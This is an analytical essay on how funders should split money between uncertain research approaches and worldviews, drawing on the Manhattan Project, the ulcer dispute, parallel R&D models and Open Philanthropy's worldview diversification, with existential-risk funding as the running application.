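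Lizzeri and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who can give any attention to a project they aren't investing in will eventually settle on the better project. The proof assumes a single decision-maker who stays indefinitely. A series of people who each serve for a short time may all study the project that gives quick answers, because none of them will stay long enough to benefit from studying the slow one. Liang and Mu call this a *learning trap*. Foundations whose programme staff change every few years could easily fall into it. With existential risk, a catastrophe could also come before the learning is complete.

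The model also treats attention as free, but reviewers charge fees, which belong in k. It further assumes that reviewers can learn as much as a funder would. Open Philanthropy's case for "giving to learn" gives a reason to doubt this. Open Philanthropy found that its willingness to fund a cause strongly affected which opportunities it came across, so it sometimes had to make grants to discover what was available. An outside expert can judge a laboratory's papers but can't know which researchers would start a laboratory if a funder showed serious interest.

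Learning by acting also carries risks that reviews mostly avoid. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson pointed out that the way to learn how policymakers will respond to existential risk is to talk to them, but that approaching the wrong people, or approaching them badly, could make governments less likely to take the subject seriously later. They had an interest in calling for more strategic research, because they were writing partly to explain why they had founded Convergence, a strategic research organisation. Still, the arithmetic of the pilot supports their warning, since a 17% chance that it ruins both approaches would cancel its benefit even if its result were certain to arrive in time.

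### Choosing which studies to repeat

The pilot's value came from assumed probabilities, such as the 20% chance that B's idea was sound. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) give a method that avoids assuming such probabilities. They consider someone who has one study of a programme and can adopt the programme, reject it, or pay for a second study before deciding. They define the *A-value* of the first study as the break-even cost of the second, so the second study is worth doing if it costs less than the A-value.

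They calculate it by choosing the decision rule whose largest expected *regret*, across all possible true effects of the programme, is as small as possible. Regret is the good lost through wrong decisions plus the cost of any further study. The rule is to adopt a programme after a strongly positive first result, reject it after a strongly negative one, and collect more data in between. The calculation needs only the first study's estimate, its standard error (a measure of its imprecision), and the precision of the planned second study, which they usually set equal to that of the first.

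The A-value is higher when the first result is closer to zero relative to its standard error, because the right decision is then less clear. When two results are the same number of standard errors from zero, the A-value is higher for the less precise study, because a wrong decision could do more damage.

GiveWell is one of their examples. Let κ be the good GiveWell could do per dollar elsewhere, K the amount it might spend on the programme, and C its contribution to a second study. The study is worth funding if κC/K is below the A-value. Doubling K therefore doubles the most that GiveWell should pay for the study. This restates the pilot's condition about later money.

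Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash transfers, assuming a $10 million programme whose benefits last a year. The median break-even cost was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000, so a few studies accounted for most of the value. If a second study cost $500,000, only three of the 42 would deserve one. For a funder with a fixed research budget, they recommend funding studies in order of A-value per dollar of study cost until the money runs out. With ten equally expensive studies to fund, eight of the method's choices were also among the ten with the highest p-values, meaning the weakest evidence of any effect. One difference involved evaluations in Kenya and Bangladesh. The Kenyan result was less conclusive, but the Bangladeshi one was about ten times less precise, and its break-even cost was $198,000, compared with $30,000 for the Kenyan one.

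The method's top choice depends heavily on not assuming a prior. A study in Nepal found that transfers slightly reduced consumption, with a standard error almost ten times the size of the estimate. It ranked first of the 42, with a break-even cost of $6.8 million. When Epanomeritakis and Viviano instead estimated a prior from all the programmes together, the Nepal study ranked near the bottom. That prior gets 99.7% of the weight, so a second study as imprecise as the first would almost never change the decision, which makes it similar to the pilot with 60% false positives.

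In their simulations, the A-value rule did better than this alternative. But the simulations treated every programme's published estimate as its true effect, even when it was implausibly extreme, which disadvantages any method that discounts extreme estimates. A funder with a believable prior has good reason to use it.

For work on existential risk, a funder usually has neither a believable prior nor an estimate with a standard error, and so can't calculate an A-value for approach B. The method also leaves out the benefits lost while the second study runs. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider that reasonable when the wait is short compared with the period over which the policy matters. It is a poor assumption for research that must finish before a dangerous technology arrives.

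### The sceptic's version

Someone who thinks an approach is probably useless can also pay to learn about it. Wildeford (2013), in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, agreed that the far future mattered more than anything else but did not believe anyone knew how to influence it reliably. He thought estimates for speculative causes deserved little trust, since estimates had gone badly wrong even in global health. Advocates of deworming had claimed it bought a year of healthy life for $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the calculation, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43.

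Wildeford decided to give to GiveWell's top charities unless a donation elsewhere would teach him something about impact. A funder who ranks existential risk first and hedges within it starts from the opposite position, but both can support the same speculative project without believing that it will succeed, provided its result could redirect their later giving. Wildeford insisted on separating donations made to learn from donations made for their direct impact, so that donors don't start treating a project they funded to learn from as a proven way of doing good.

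A pilot is not worth funding if the donor is too sceptical of the idea it tests. With the pilot that has 20% false positives, even a good result leaves B behind A if the donor gives B's idea less than an 8.7% chance of being sound, so the pilot is worthless. If the pilot costs 5% of the budget, that chance must be at least 11% to justify funding it. A donor who puts the chance at 2% should not fund the pilot, even to appear open-minded.

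Wildeford thought opportunities to learn from donating were rare. Many promising organisations did not measure their results well enough, or did not publish enough, for a donor to learn anything from supporting them. Others already had all the money they needed, so another donation would produce no new information. He doubted that the typical donor could find the exceptions and suggested leaving the larger experiments to foundations and specialists.

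### Whether "we will learn from it" can excuse any grant

Almost any grant teaches somebody something, so learning alone can't justify an exploratory grant. Otherwise, a funder could defend any failed project or weak proposal. The pilot with 60% false positives, for example, produces real information but has no value to the funder. A funder who proposes an exploratory grant can say in advance which result would change its later funding.

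A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* asked how anybody would know if MIRI were like the social programmes that sound plausible but achieve nothing. Someone replied that signs of this could include diminishing returns to MIRI's research whatever strategy it tried, surprising progress by outsiders on the same problems, and independent assessors consistently rejecting its basic assumptions. A funder could look for all of these without making a large grant, and Open Philanthropy later commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's work.

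Another suggestion in the same discussion was to give MIRI $150 million for basic research and wait 15 to 20 years. The objection applies to proposals like this. If a $150 million test were as accurate as the pilot with 20% false positives, it would be worthwhile only for funders who controlled more than about $730 million in total, and only if the answer came in time. A different commenter there supported MIRI because the time left before advanced AI seemed uncomfortably short. On that view, a 20-year test might well end after the decision it was meant to inform.

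The objection is harder to answer in practice than in principle, because the funder supplies the numbers, and a programme officer who likes a project can find ones that justify it. Lowering the assumed false-positive rate from 60% to 20% raises the pilot's value from zero to 2.6 points, and nobody has measured that rate for pilot grants in AI safety.

A funder's record over many grants is harder to adjust. If its pilots were as good as the one with 20% false positives, about 30% of them should have changed the main grant. The chance that ten independent pilots of that quality would all leave it unchanged is less than 3%. A funder with that record either overestimated how much its pilots could show or ignored results that should have changed its mind, and either way the pilots were not worth their cost.

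## Two historical comparisons: routes to the atomic bomb and the cause of ulcers

In the spring of 1942, American scientists were trying to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and they did not have time to finish testing one method before starting the next. They had four plausible ways of making the material for a bomb. Three of them, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge, would extract the rare form of uranium that could fuel a bomb. The fourth would produce plutonium, an element that nobody had yet made in visible quantities.

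### Four routes to a bomb

James Conant, the president of Harvard and the project's main scientific adviser, had to recommend how to spend the money. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Conant & the Bomb*, an excerpt from James Hershberg's biography of him, he could fund every route, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or bet on one and risk having no bomb. He had little evidence to guide him. Scientists had estimated in January when each method would produce results, but Smyth called these forecasts "no more than guesses" in the government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

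Conant chose to fund every method, mainly because he thought the Germans might be up to a year ahead and that a three-month delay could be fatal. He also had a political reason. He told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, that scientists whose method was rejected might take their case to the public or to the country's top physicists. Avoiding such a dispute would have made a bomb more likely only if the dispute would have slowed the work.

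On 23 May, Conant and the heads of the research programmes recommended pushing all four routes towards production as fast as possible, and President Roosevelt approved on 17 June. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist Scherer (2011) counts five routes and puts the expected cost of each at about $100 million. Earlier research had cost far less. The government's first payment for uranium work, in February 1940, was $6,000, and the contracts in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* include $23,500 for the University of Virginia and $305,000 for the University of California.

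According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the project's military committee cancelled the centrifuge on 12 November that year, after parts of the test model repeatedly failed. It moved the other three routes to full scale without pilot plants. On 28 December, Roosevelt approved a plan that itemised $500 million of spending.

Opinions about the best route changed so often that a funder who put everything into the current favourite would have switched routes almost every year. Scherer reports that in December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. By the following autumn, the favourite was electromagnetic separation, and the scientific committee considered backing it alone until Conant talked its members out of it. Weeks later, a review committee put gaseous diffusion first and wanted only a small electromagnetic plant. In July 1943, the Los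 Alamos laboratory warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, then doubled the electromagnetic plant and gave gaseous diffusion a smaller role. By mid-1944 even the British, who had recommended gaseous diffusion alone in 1941, had given up on it.

A method the project had passed over also proved useful. A government committee rejected liquid thermal diffusion in 1940, and Bush and Conant concluded in 1942 that it would take too long. The physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, which was interested in nuclear power for submarines. In April 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, told Groves about the plant Abelson was building. Groves had not been following the Navy's work, but he soon ordered a plant about 20 times as large to feed the electromagnetic plant.

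Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the cost of each plant to the end of 1945:

| Route | Main decisions | Cost of production plant |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Full scale, November 1942; smaller role, late summer 1943 | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic separation | Full scale, November 1942; doubled, 1943 | $478 million |
| Plutonium | Full scale, November 1942 | $390 million |
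| Liquid thermal diffusion | Rejected, 1940 and 1942; adopted, 1944 | $16 million |
| Centrifuge | Cancelled, November 1942 | None |

These plants account for $1.4 billion of the $1.89 billion total, and research and development for only $70 million, less than 4%. The government therefore learned that the centrifuge was a poor bet by spending a tiny fraction of what a centrifuge plant would have cost.

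After November 1942, most of the money went to hedging against the failure of any one route to the bomb. The three uranium plants cost about $1 billion. With hindsight, plutonium alone would have been enough for a bomb by August 1945, since the Nagasaki bomb used it, but nobody could count on that in 1942. DuPont, the chemical company that Groves was asking to build the plutonium plant, thought mass production by 1945 was possible only under the best circumstances, and unlikely even then.

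The routes also complemented each other, which the planners had not expected. In May 1942 they looked like substitutes, because any one of them might be enough. By 1944 none of the uranium plants could produce enough bomb material alone, so Groves fed partly enriched uranium from one plant into another. Uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation combined.

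One success is weak evidence for hedging in general, and a project that hedged as widely and failed would be much less famous. The spending also made sense only if a delay was as dangerous as Conant thought. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

### Nelson's model of parallel development

Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, worked out when it pays to develop several designs at once. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended this when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. In a 1961 article he gave an example, which Scherer reproduces. The Air Force wants one new fighter aircraft and proceeds as follows:

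1. It builds one or more prototypes at the same time. Each costs $10 million, and all are ready after 20 months.
2. It tests them. Each design has a 40% chance of being good, which means that finishing it will take another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is poor, and finishing it will take $100 million and 50 months.
3. It finishes one design, choosing a good one if it has any, and drops the rest.

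With n prototypes, the chance that all are poor is 0.6ⁿ, so the expected cost is 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ million dollars and the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
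| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

The second prototype cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%. That saves an average of $12 million in later development, which is more than the prototype costs. A third prototype saves another $7.2 million on average, so it is worth building only if the Air Force also values the time it saves.

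Scherer added the bottom row of the table to object that Nelson had compared only strategies that build all the prototypes at once. The Air Force could instead build one, test it, and start another only if the design was poor. This strategy is the cheapest and the slowest, and it beats building two at once if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. Nelson's case for parallel work therefore depends on urgency more than his example suggests.

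The value of a second prototype also depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose each test gives the right answer with probability a, whether the design is good or poor. The second prototype saves 12 × (2a − 1) million dollars in development costs. If the tests are right 90% of the time, this is $9.6 million, which no longer covers the cost of the prototype. If we also count each month of delay as a $1 million cost, the prototype is worth building only if the tests are right at least 76% of the time. If the tests are no better than a coin toss, the extra prototypes are a waste of money, as the least accurate pilot grant was.

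The bomb project fits this model until November 1942. Its managers ran several cheap research programmes, learned that one method was failing, and dropped it. They then departed from the model and built three routes at full scale. In Nelson's example, even a poor design eventually flies, so finishing two aircraft would gain nothing. A route to the bomb, however, could fail completely or succeed only after the war, and in late 1942 nobody had a test that could show which ones would.

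In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) list three benefits of parallel work: it can give better information for a decision, keep options open, and hedge against a bad outcome. The bomb project got all three. The research that eliminated the centrifuge cost little, as did the Navy's work on thermal diffusion, which kept that option open, but the hedge took most of the budget.

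### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Groves could see most of the competing methods and decide what to do with each. In most sciences nobody has that power, and a promising idea can lose nearly all its support without anyone deciding that it should.

For decades, doctors disagreed about whether excess stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) cites the dispute as a case of a scientific community settling too early. Early studies favoured the acid theory. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients showed no sign of bacteria living there, and research on the bacterial theory nearly disappeared. In 1984, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that most patients with ulcers carried a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Antibiotics later became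 a standard treatment, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history to motivate a model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In the model, researchers choose between two methods without knowing which succeeds more often. In each round, every researcher uses the method that currently looks better to them, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If the better method happens to give poor results early on and everyone hears about it, they may all switch to the other one. They then get no new evidence about the better method, so they never find out that they were wrong.

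Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups in which each researcher saw only a few colleagues' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse method. Stubborn initial beliefs also protected a fully connected group, because some researchers kept using the better method after unlucky early results, long enough for the results to improve. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected could take far too long to agree.

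A simpler example shows why sharing can hurt. Suppose two groups of doctors are testing a new treatment that cures 60% of patients, while the old one is known to cure 50%. Each group treats ten patients and drops the new treatment if fewer than half of the patients whose results it has seen recover. If the groups keep their results to themselves, each has a 17% chance of wrongly dropping the better treatment, but there is only a 3% chance that both do. If they share, each has results from 20 patients, and its chance of wrongly dropping the treatment falls to 13%. But because both groups now see the same results, they make the same decision, so the chance that nobody is left studying the treatment rises to 13%.

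### How far Zollman's result extends

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, replied that Zollman's result holds only in a narrow range of hard problems. They ran the same kind of model with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped when there were few researchers, each round produced little data, and the two methods had very similar success rates. In Zollman's simulations, those rates differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. When learning was easier, the fully connected groups also nearly always found the better method, and found it faster.

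The same happens in the example with two groups of doctors. When each group treats 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that both drop the better treatment is about 0.03% if they don't share results and 0.2% if they do. That difference is too small to justify hiding useful results.

Other kinds of models show a related trade-off. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates researchers looking for the best combination of many interacting decisions. When the researchers copied successful colleagues more often, they progressed faster at first but explored less in the long run. This also happens because the problem is hard, with many solutions that look good until someone finds a better one.

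The ulcer case is a doubtful example of Zollman's mechanism. In his model, misleading evidence arises by chance, and more evidence of the same kind would correct it. Palmer used a stain that did not show the bacterium well, so repeating his study with the same stain would probably have repeated his mistake. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. If so, sharing Palmer's results less widely would not have prevented this.

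The case does support paying someone to check a rejected idea again, preferably with a different method. A funder can do this without restricting communication. Suppose the two groups of doctors share everything, and a funder responds to a discouraging first result by paying for another 50 patients to receive the new treatment. The chance that the doctors abandon the better treatment then falls from 13% to about 2%. If the first result is encouraging, the funder pays nothing, because the doctors continue with the new treatment anyway.

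Zollman's result may well apply to research on existential risk, because the fields are small and there is little evidence about which approach is better. But the reply by Rosenstock and her colleagues makes this hard to rely on, because the benefit of limiting communication depends on how much the approaches differ, which nobody knows.

### Dividing the labour when everyone agrees

In Zollman's model, diversity is valuable because researchers might be wrong about which method is better. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community should divide its work even when its members all correctly agree about which theory is most likely to succeed. He reasoned that extra researchers, like extra dollars, bring diminishing returns.

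Suppose the earlier example of approaches A and B had 100 researchers to divide instead of $100 million. The best division is again about 70 on A and 30 on B, which raises the chance of success from 17.3% to 18.9%, even though all the researchers think A is the better approach.

If each researcher joins the most promising approach, they will all choose A. Kitcher suggested that ambition could do better than a pure love of truth, because a researcher who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to avoid the crowd. Suppose everyone on a successful approach shares the credit equally. Researchers will then move to B until the expected credit per person is the same on both approaches, which happens with about 91 on A and 9 on B. The chance of success is then 18.1%, so ambition achieves roughly half of the possible gain. A funder could achieve the rest by paying people to work on B.

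Ambition may also work less well over several generations. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated a community in which successful laboratories train the people who start new ones. Laboratories doing risky work sometimes flourished because their rare successes brought so much credit. But if their students could not repeat those successes, cautious laboratories gradually took over. In that case, a community may lose a useful mixture of risky and cautious work, which gives an outside funder more reason to support the risky work.

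On Kitcher's argument, if researchers agree on which theory is best, the first researcher should work on it, but the hundredth should not necessarily do the same. As with money, the argument fails if the other theory can succeed only in cases where the best one also does.

### Measurable results and second attempts

In both historical cases, people could measure success. Groves could weigh the enriched uranium a plant produced, and doctors could see whether a patient's ulcer healed. Researchers trying to reduce existential risk can measure intermediate results, but an approach may pass every available test and still fail in the one situation that matters. In Nelson's terms, they can build prototypes but don't know how accurate the tests are. This weakens the case for funding several approaches and then narrowing to the best.

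People could also try again after a failure. The centrifuge was a dead end in 1942, but according to Scherer it later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Doctors could return to the bacterial theory 30 years after dismissing it, although many patients suffered needlessly in between. Scherer's cheap strategy of trying one design after another also assumes that the Air Force will still exist if the first design falls short. If an approach to preventing extinction fails completely, nobody will be left to fund the next one.

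Insurance is more valuable when there is no second attempt, and learning is harder without reliable tests. Together, these conditions favour funding several routes through to the end, as Groves did in the expensive part of the bomb project. A small grant to a neglected approach provides very little protection unless someone can expand the approach in time. Thermal diffusion became useful because Abelson already had a design and a plant under construction, and because Groves had the money, the steam supply and several months in which to build a much larger plant.

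## Open Philanthropy's division of money between worldviews

In 2016, Open Philanthropy funded work on pandemics, advanced AI, farm animals and criminal justice. Unlike Groves's uranium plants, these causes had no common product by which to compare them. That December, Karnofsky explained why the foundation would not pick just one. He called its policy worldview diversification, which meant putting significant money behind each worldview that it found highly plausible. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty, and he thought these disagreements were often hard to separate.

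### The case for choosing one worldview

Karnofsky started with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If two years of each hen's life become 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life.

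Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should therefore think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If a hen's year is worth a hundredth of a person's, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do none. The two do equal good per dollar only if a hen's year is worth about a ten-thousandth of a person's, and it would be a coincidence if the right figure were close to that.

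So one worldview is probably a much better guide than the others, and a risk-neutral funder might as well follow its best guess about which one, even if that guess is unlikely to be right. Suppose grants based on one worldview would do 10,000 times as much good as other grants if that worldview were right. With a 1% chance that it is right, those grants are still 100 times as good in expectation.

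### Ten worldviews

Karnofsky's first reason for dividing the money was diminishing returns. He supposed, as before, that ten times the money does only twice the good, and imagined ten worldviews, one of which does five times as much good with $10 million as each of the other nine. If $10 million does one unit of good under each of those nine, a foundation with $100 million does 2 × 5 = 10 units by giving it all to the best worldview, and 5 + 9 = 14 units by giving $10 million to each of the ten.

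If the best worldview is m times as good as the others, concentrating the money on it yields 2m units, and spreading the money evenly yields m + 9. Spreading evenly therefore does better only if m is less than nine.

A foundation can also give its favourite worldview more than a tenth of its money but less than all of it. Finding the best split requires the whole curve of returns, and Karnofsky's guess gives only one point on it. A simple assumption is that every tenfold increase in money doubles the good done, which makes the good done by x dollars proportional to x^0.301. The best split makes the last dollar equally valuable in every worldview, so the favourite should get m^1.43 times as much as each of the others. The table gives the results in units of good.

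| Advantage of the favourite (m) | All to the favourite | Even spread | Best split | Favourite's share of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 100 | 200 | 109 | 201.7 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,009 | 2,000.6 | 99.95% |

When the favourite is five times as good, the foundation does best by giving it about half the money. When it is 100 times as good, the best division of $1 billion gives each of the other nine worldviews about $1.4 million and gains less than 1% over giving the favourite everything. Even those small grants result from the assumed power-law curve, which makes the first dollar to any worldview enormously valuable. On a curve with a limited starting slope, like the one for approaches A and B, the other nine might get nothing.

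Someone who thinks existential risk reduction is vastly more important than anything else therefore can't use diminishing returns to defend giving it only half the budget. Karnofsky accepted this, writing that the argument held only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value, and that an advantage of orders of magnitude "likely outweighs the issue of diminishing returns." He also didn't recommend the policy to people who were highly confident in one cause, or to individual donors, even those giving $100,000 a year.

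Karnofsky thought that hidden mistakes strengthened the case for spreading. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading then yields at least 1,008 units, while concentration yields about 208 on average. But this assumption also makes the worldviews nearly equal in expected value. Each has a 10% chance of being the exceptional one, which raises the favourite's expected value to 104 units and each of the others' to 100.8. Spreading does much better here because the favourite is only 3% better than the rest, which means the foundation's ranking of worldviews is almost worthless. A foundation that could discover which worldview was exceptional would get 2,000 units by backing it, about twice what spreading achieves.

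### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky's second argument does not require comparing worldviews on one scale. He imagined people with different values negotiating before they knew how much money each would have, a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". They might agree that anyone who ended up with far more than the others would give some money to everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns.

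Suppose there are ten such people, and one of them, chosen at random, will receive $100 million. Without an agreement, the winner spends it all on one cause and gets two units of good by their own standard. Each person has a 10% chance of winning, so each expects 0.2 units. If they agree beforehand to split the money equally, every cause gets $10 million and each person gets one unit for certain. The winner gets half as much good as they would have without the agreement, but everyone's expected amount is five times higher before the winner is chosen.

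The agreement works no matter how important each person thinks their own cause is, because nobody has to compare their units with anyone else's. It still depends on diminishing returns, because if ten times the money did ten times the good, each person would expect one unit with or without the agreement.

Karnofsky was writing for a foundation that was unsure of its values. He thought that choosing a worldview could be like choosing which of these people to sympathise with most, and that a foundation torn between them had reason to treat them fairly. A foundation that was sure of its values might ask why it should honour a deal that nobody made.

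The argument is of little use to a funder dividing money between approaches to a single risk. Supporters of two approaches to AI safety want to prevent the same catastrophe but disagree about what will work. Behind a veil of ignorance, they would agree to whichever division made the catastrophe least likely.

### What a foundation learns by spreading

Karnofsky's case for building staff capacity depends on learning, so unlike the previous two arguments, it would not apply to a foundation that planned to spend all its money tomorrow and close. He thought that within ten years some worldview other than the foundation's current best guess might look much stronger than the rest, which gave trained staff option value.

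Keeping this option open need not cost much. In his experience, having one full-time person on a cause was hugely valuable, as long as one to three colleagues knew enough to give feedback. Returns generally seemed to diminish rapidly with more staff. Option value can therefore justify a small team and enough grants to keep it informed, but it is a poor reason to give a second-choice worldview a third of the budget.

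Working in several causes also lets a foundation test its judgement. Suppose a funder with good judgement has a 20% chance of a major success in each cause, and one with poor judgement has a 5% chance. Failure in a single cause tells the foundation little, since the good funder fails 80% of the time and the poor one 95%. In ten independent causes, the good funder fails in all of them only 11% of the time and the poor one 60%, so ten failures would be a serious warning. Karnofsky noted that the benefit was limited, because the foundation was making few bets and had reasoned about them all in similar ways.

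He also mentioned another kind of learning, in which staff apply lessons from one field to another. He listed three other benefits: appealing to more donors, helping the press understand the foundation's values, and keeping staff motivated.

None of this learning is likely to reveal which worldview is right. A successful campaign shows that pressure can get companies to stop caging hens, but it gives no evidence about how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's death from malaria.

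### Estimates too fragile to act on

Karnofsky objected to putting probabilities on the worldviews, calculating their expected values and having the foundation follow the answer, because most of the numbers would be "very poorly grounded and non-robust". He knew that some people would bet on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided. His own uncertainty was of a different kind, which he found hard to model formally, and it led him to treat the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable.

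Low probabilities alone would not justify dividing the money between worldviews. If a worldview would do 10,000 times as much good as its rivals when right, its expected advantage drops below nine only if its chance of being right is less than 0.09%. Karnofsky's estimates were much higher. In a January 2018 Open Philanthropy update, he put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would one day accept that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than a count of the lives saved today would suggest. In an ordinary expected value calculation, that estimate multiplies the value of preventing extinction by at least 100 billion, which no plausible curve of diminishing returns could offset. Dividing the money therefore depends on refusing to make this calculation.

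The 2018 update gave a respectable reason for refusing, which is that the result can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a hen matters 1% as much as a person or 0.0001% as much. If the unit is a person, a hen is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so one person equals 200 hens. If the unit is a hen, a person is worth either 100 or 1,000,000 hens, which averages about 500,000. The same beliefs give two exchange rates that differ by a factor of 2,500. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

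This objection is strong when worldviews disagree about whose welfare counts, including how much to value people who will exist only if humanity survives. It is much weaker within existential risk, because a funder comparing work on pandemics with work on AI can measure both by their effect on humanity's chance of survival. If one of those estimates is fragile, the remedy is to move it towards a prior guess, as in the correction for the optimiser's curse, rather than to treat the two options as roughly equal.

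### Two challenges to the size of the advantage

Another way to defend a division is to argue that existential risk reduction is not so far ahead. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the far future matters most but splits the value of an action into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 1 means taking the action, and 0 means wasting the resources. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe.

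In one example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The lower risk adds 1% of K₀, and the less valuable future subtracts 5%. Someone following Bostrom's Maxipok rule would still accept the government, because under that rule, only the chance of avoiding catastrophe matters.

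Maxipok would be a safe rule if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, since little could then be gained except by making a good future more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds no good reason to expect this. An all-powerful dictator might learn what was morally valuable and not care. Different groups might divide up the resources of space, with some using their share well and others badly. The case against Maxipok depends on early choices having permanent effects, and nobody can yet test the judgement that such "lock-in" is at least as likely this century as extinction.

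If the argument is right, work on the legal rights of digital minds or on keeping political power dispersed may be nearly as valuable as existential risk reduction. Under the power law used above, a cause a fifth as good as existential risk reduction should get a tenth as much money, and one half as good should get more than a third as much. The argument doesn't strengthen the case for funding malaria nets, because it compares only ways of improving the long-term future.

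The philosopher David Thorstad also challenges the claim that existential risk reduction has a lead over near-term causes. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* assumes that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is then (1 − r)^i, and summing over all future centuries gives an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of this century.

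Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv, whatever the level of risk. A high risk leaves more to prevent, but it also means humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and the two effects cancel. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at a 20% risk and almost 50,000 at a 0.2% risk. So people who think the risk is very high have less reason to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

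They can avoid this conclusion if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% after that, a 10% cut now is worth 160v. The same cut is worth 3v if the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries and 0.1v if it lasts for 50. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, greater wealth or the settlement of other planets will end the danger soon. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end it, which leaves a large gap in his argument for anyone who ranks AI risk first partly because of that possibility.

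Even a small probability of a short dangerous period greatly raises the value of reducing risk. A funder who gives the two-century version a 1% chance, and otherwise accepts the simplest model, should value the 10% cut at about 1.7v, 17 times its value under the simplest model alone. Thorstad's challenge is strongest for funders who, like Karnofsky, are reluctant to act on small and poorly grounded probabilities.

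Reducing existential risk can also beat the alternatives without having astronomical value. With eight billion people, a century contains about 800 billion years of life. At $100 per year of life, $1 billion spent on bed nets would save 10 million years, or 1/80,000 of that total. On Thorstad's simplest model, $1 billion spent on existential risk does as much good as the nets if it removes 1/80,000 of this century's risk, and 100 times as much if it removes 1/800. Nobody has measured how much risk $1 billion removes, so the model is compatible with splitting the money evenly between the two causes or putting nearly all of it into one.

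### From principle to budget

In the 2018 update, Open Philanthropy said it intended to apply the policy by dividing its capital into "buckets" and choosing each bucket's grants by that bucket's own standard. The three main worldviews were a "long-termist" one, which judged grants by their effect on civilisation's long-term prospects, and two "near-termist" ones, only one of which counted effects on animals.

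Dividing money between worldviews was attractive partly because the best grants under each would get funded. Suppose the foundation's single scale values hen campaigns at five years of human life per dollar, and an unusual medical grant would save two years per dollar. The medical grant would rank lower on that scale even if it were 1,000 times as good as the usual ways of helping people. The update described a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway. It also suggested that the first money given under any worldview might be exceptional in this way, since it pays for the staff who find the best grants.

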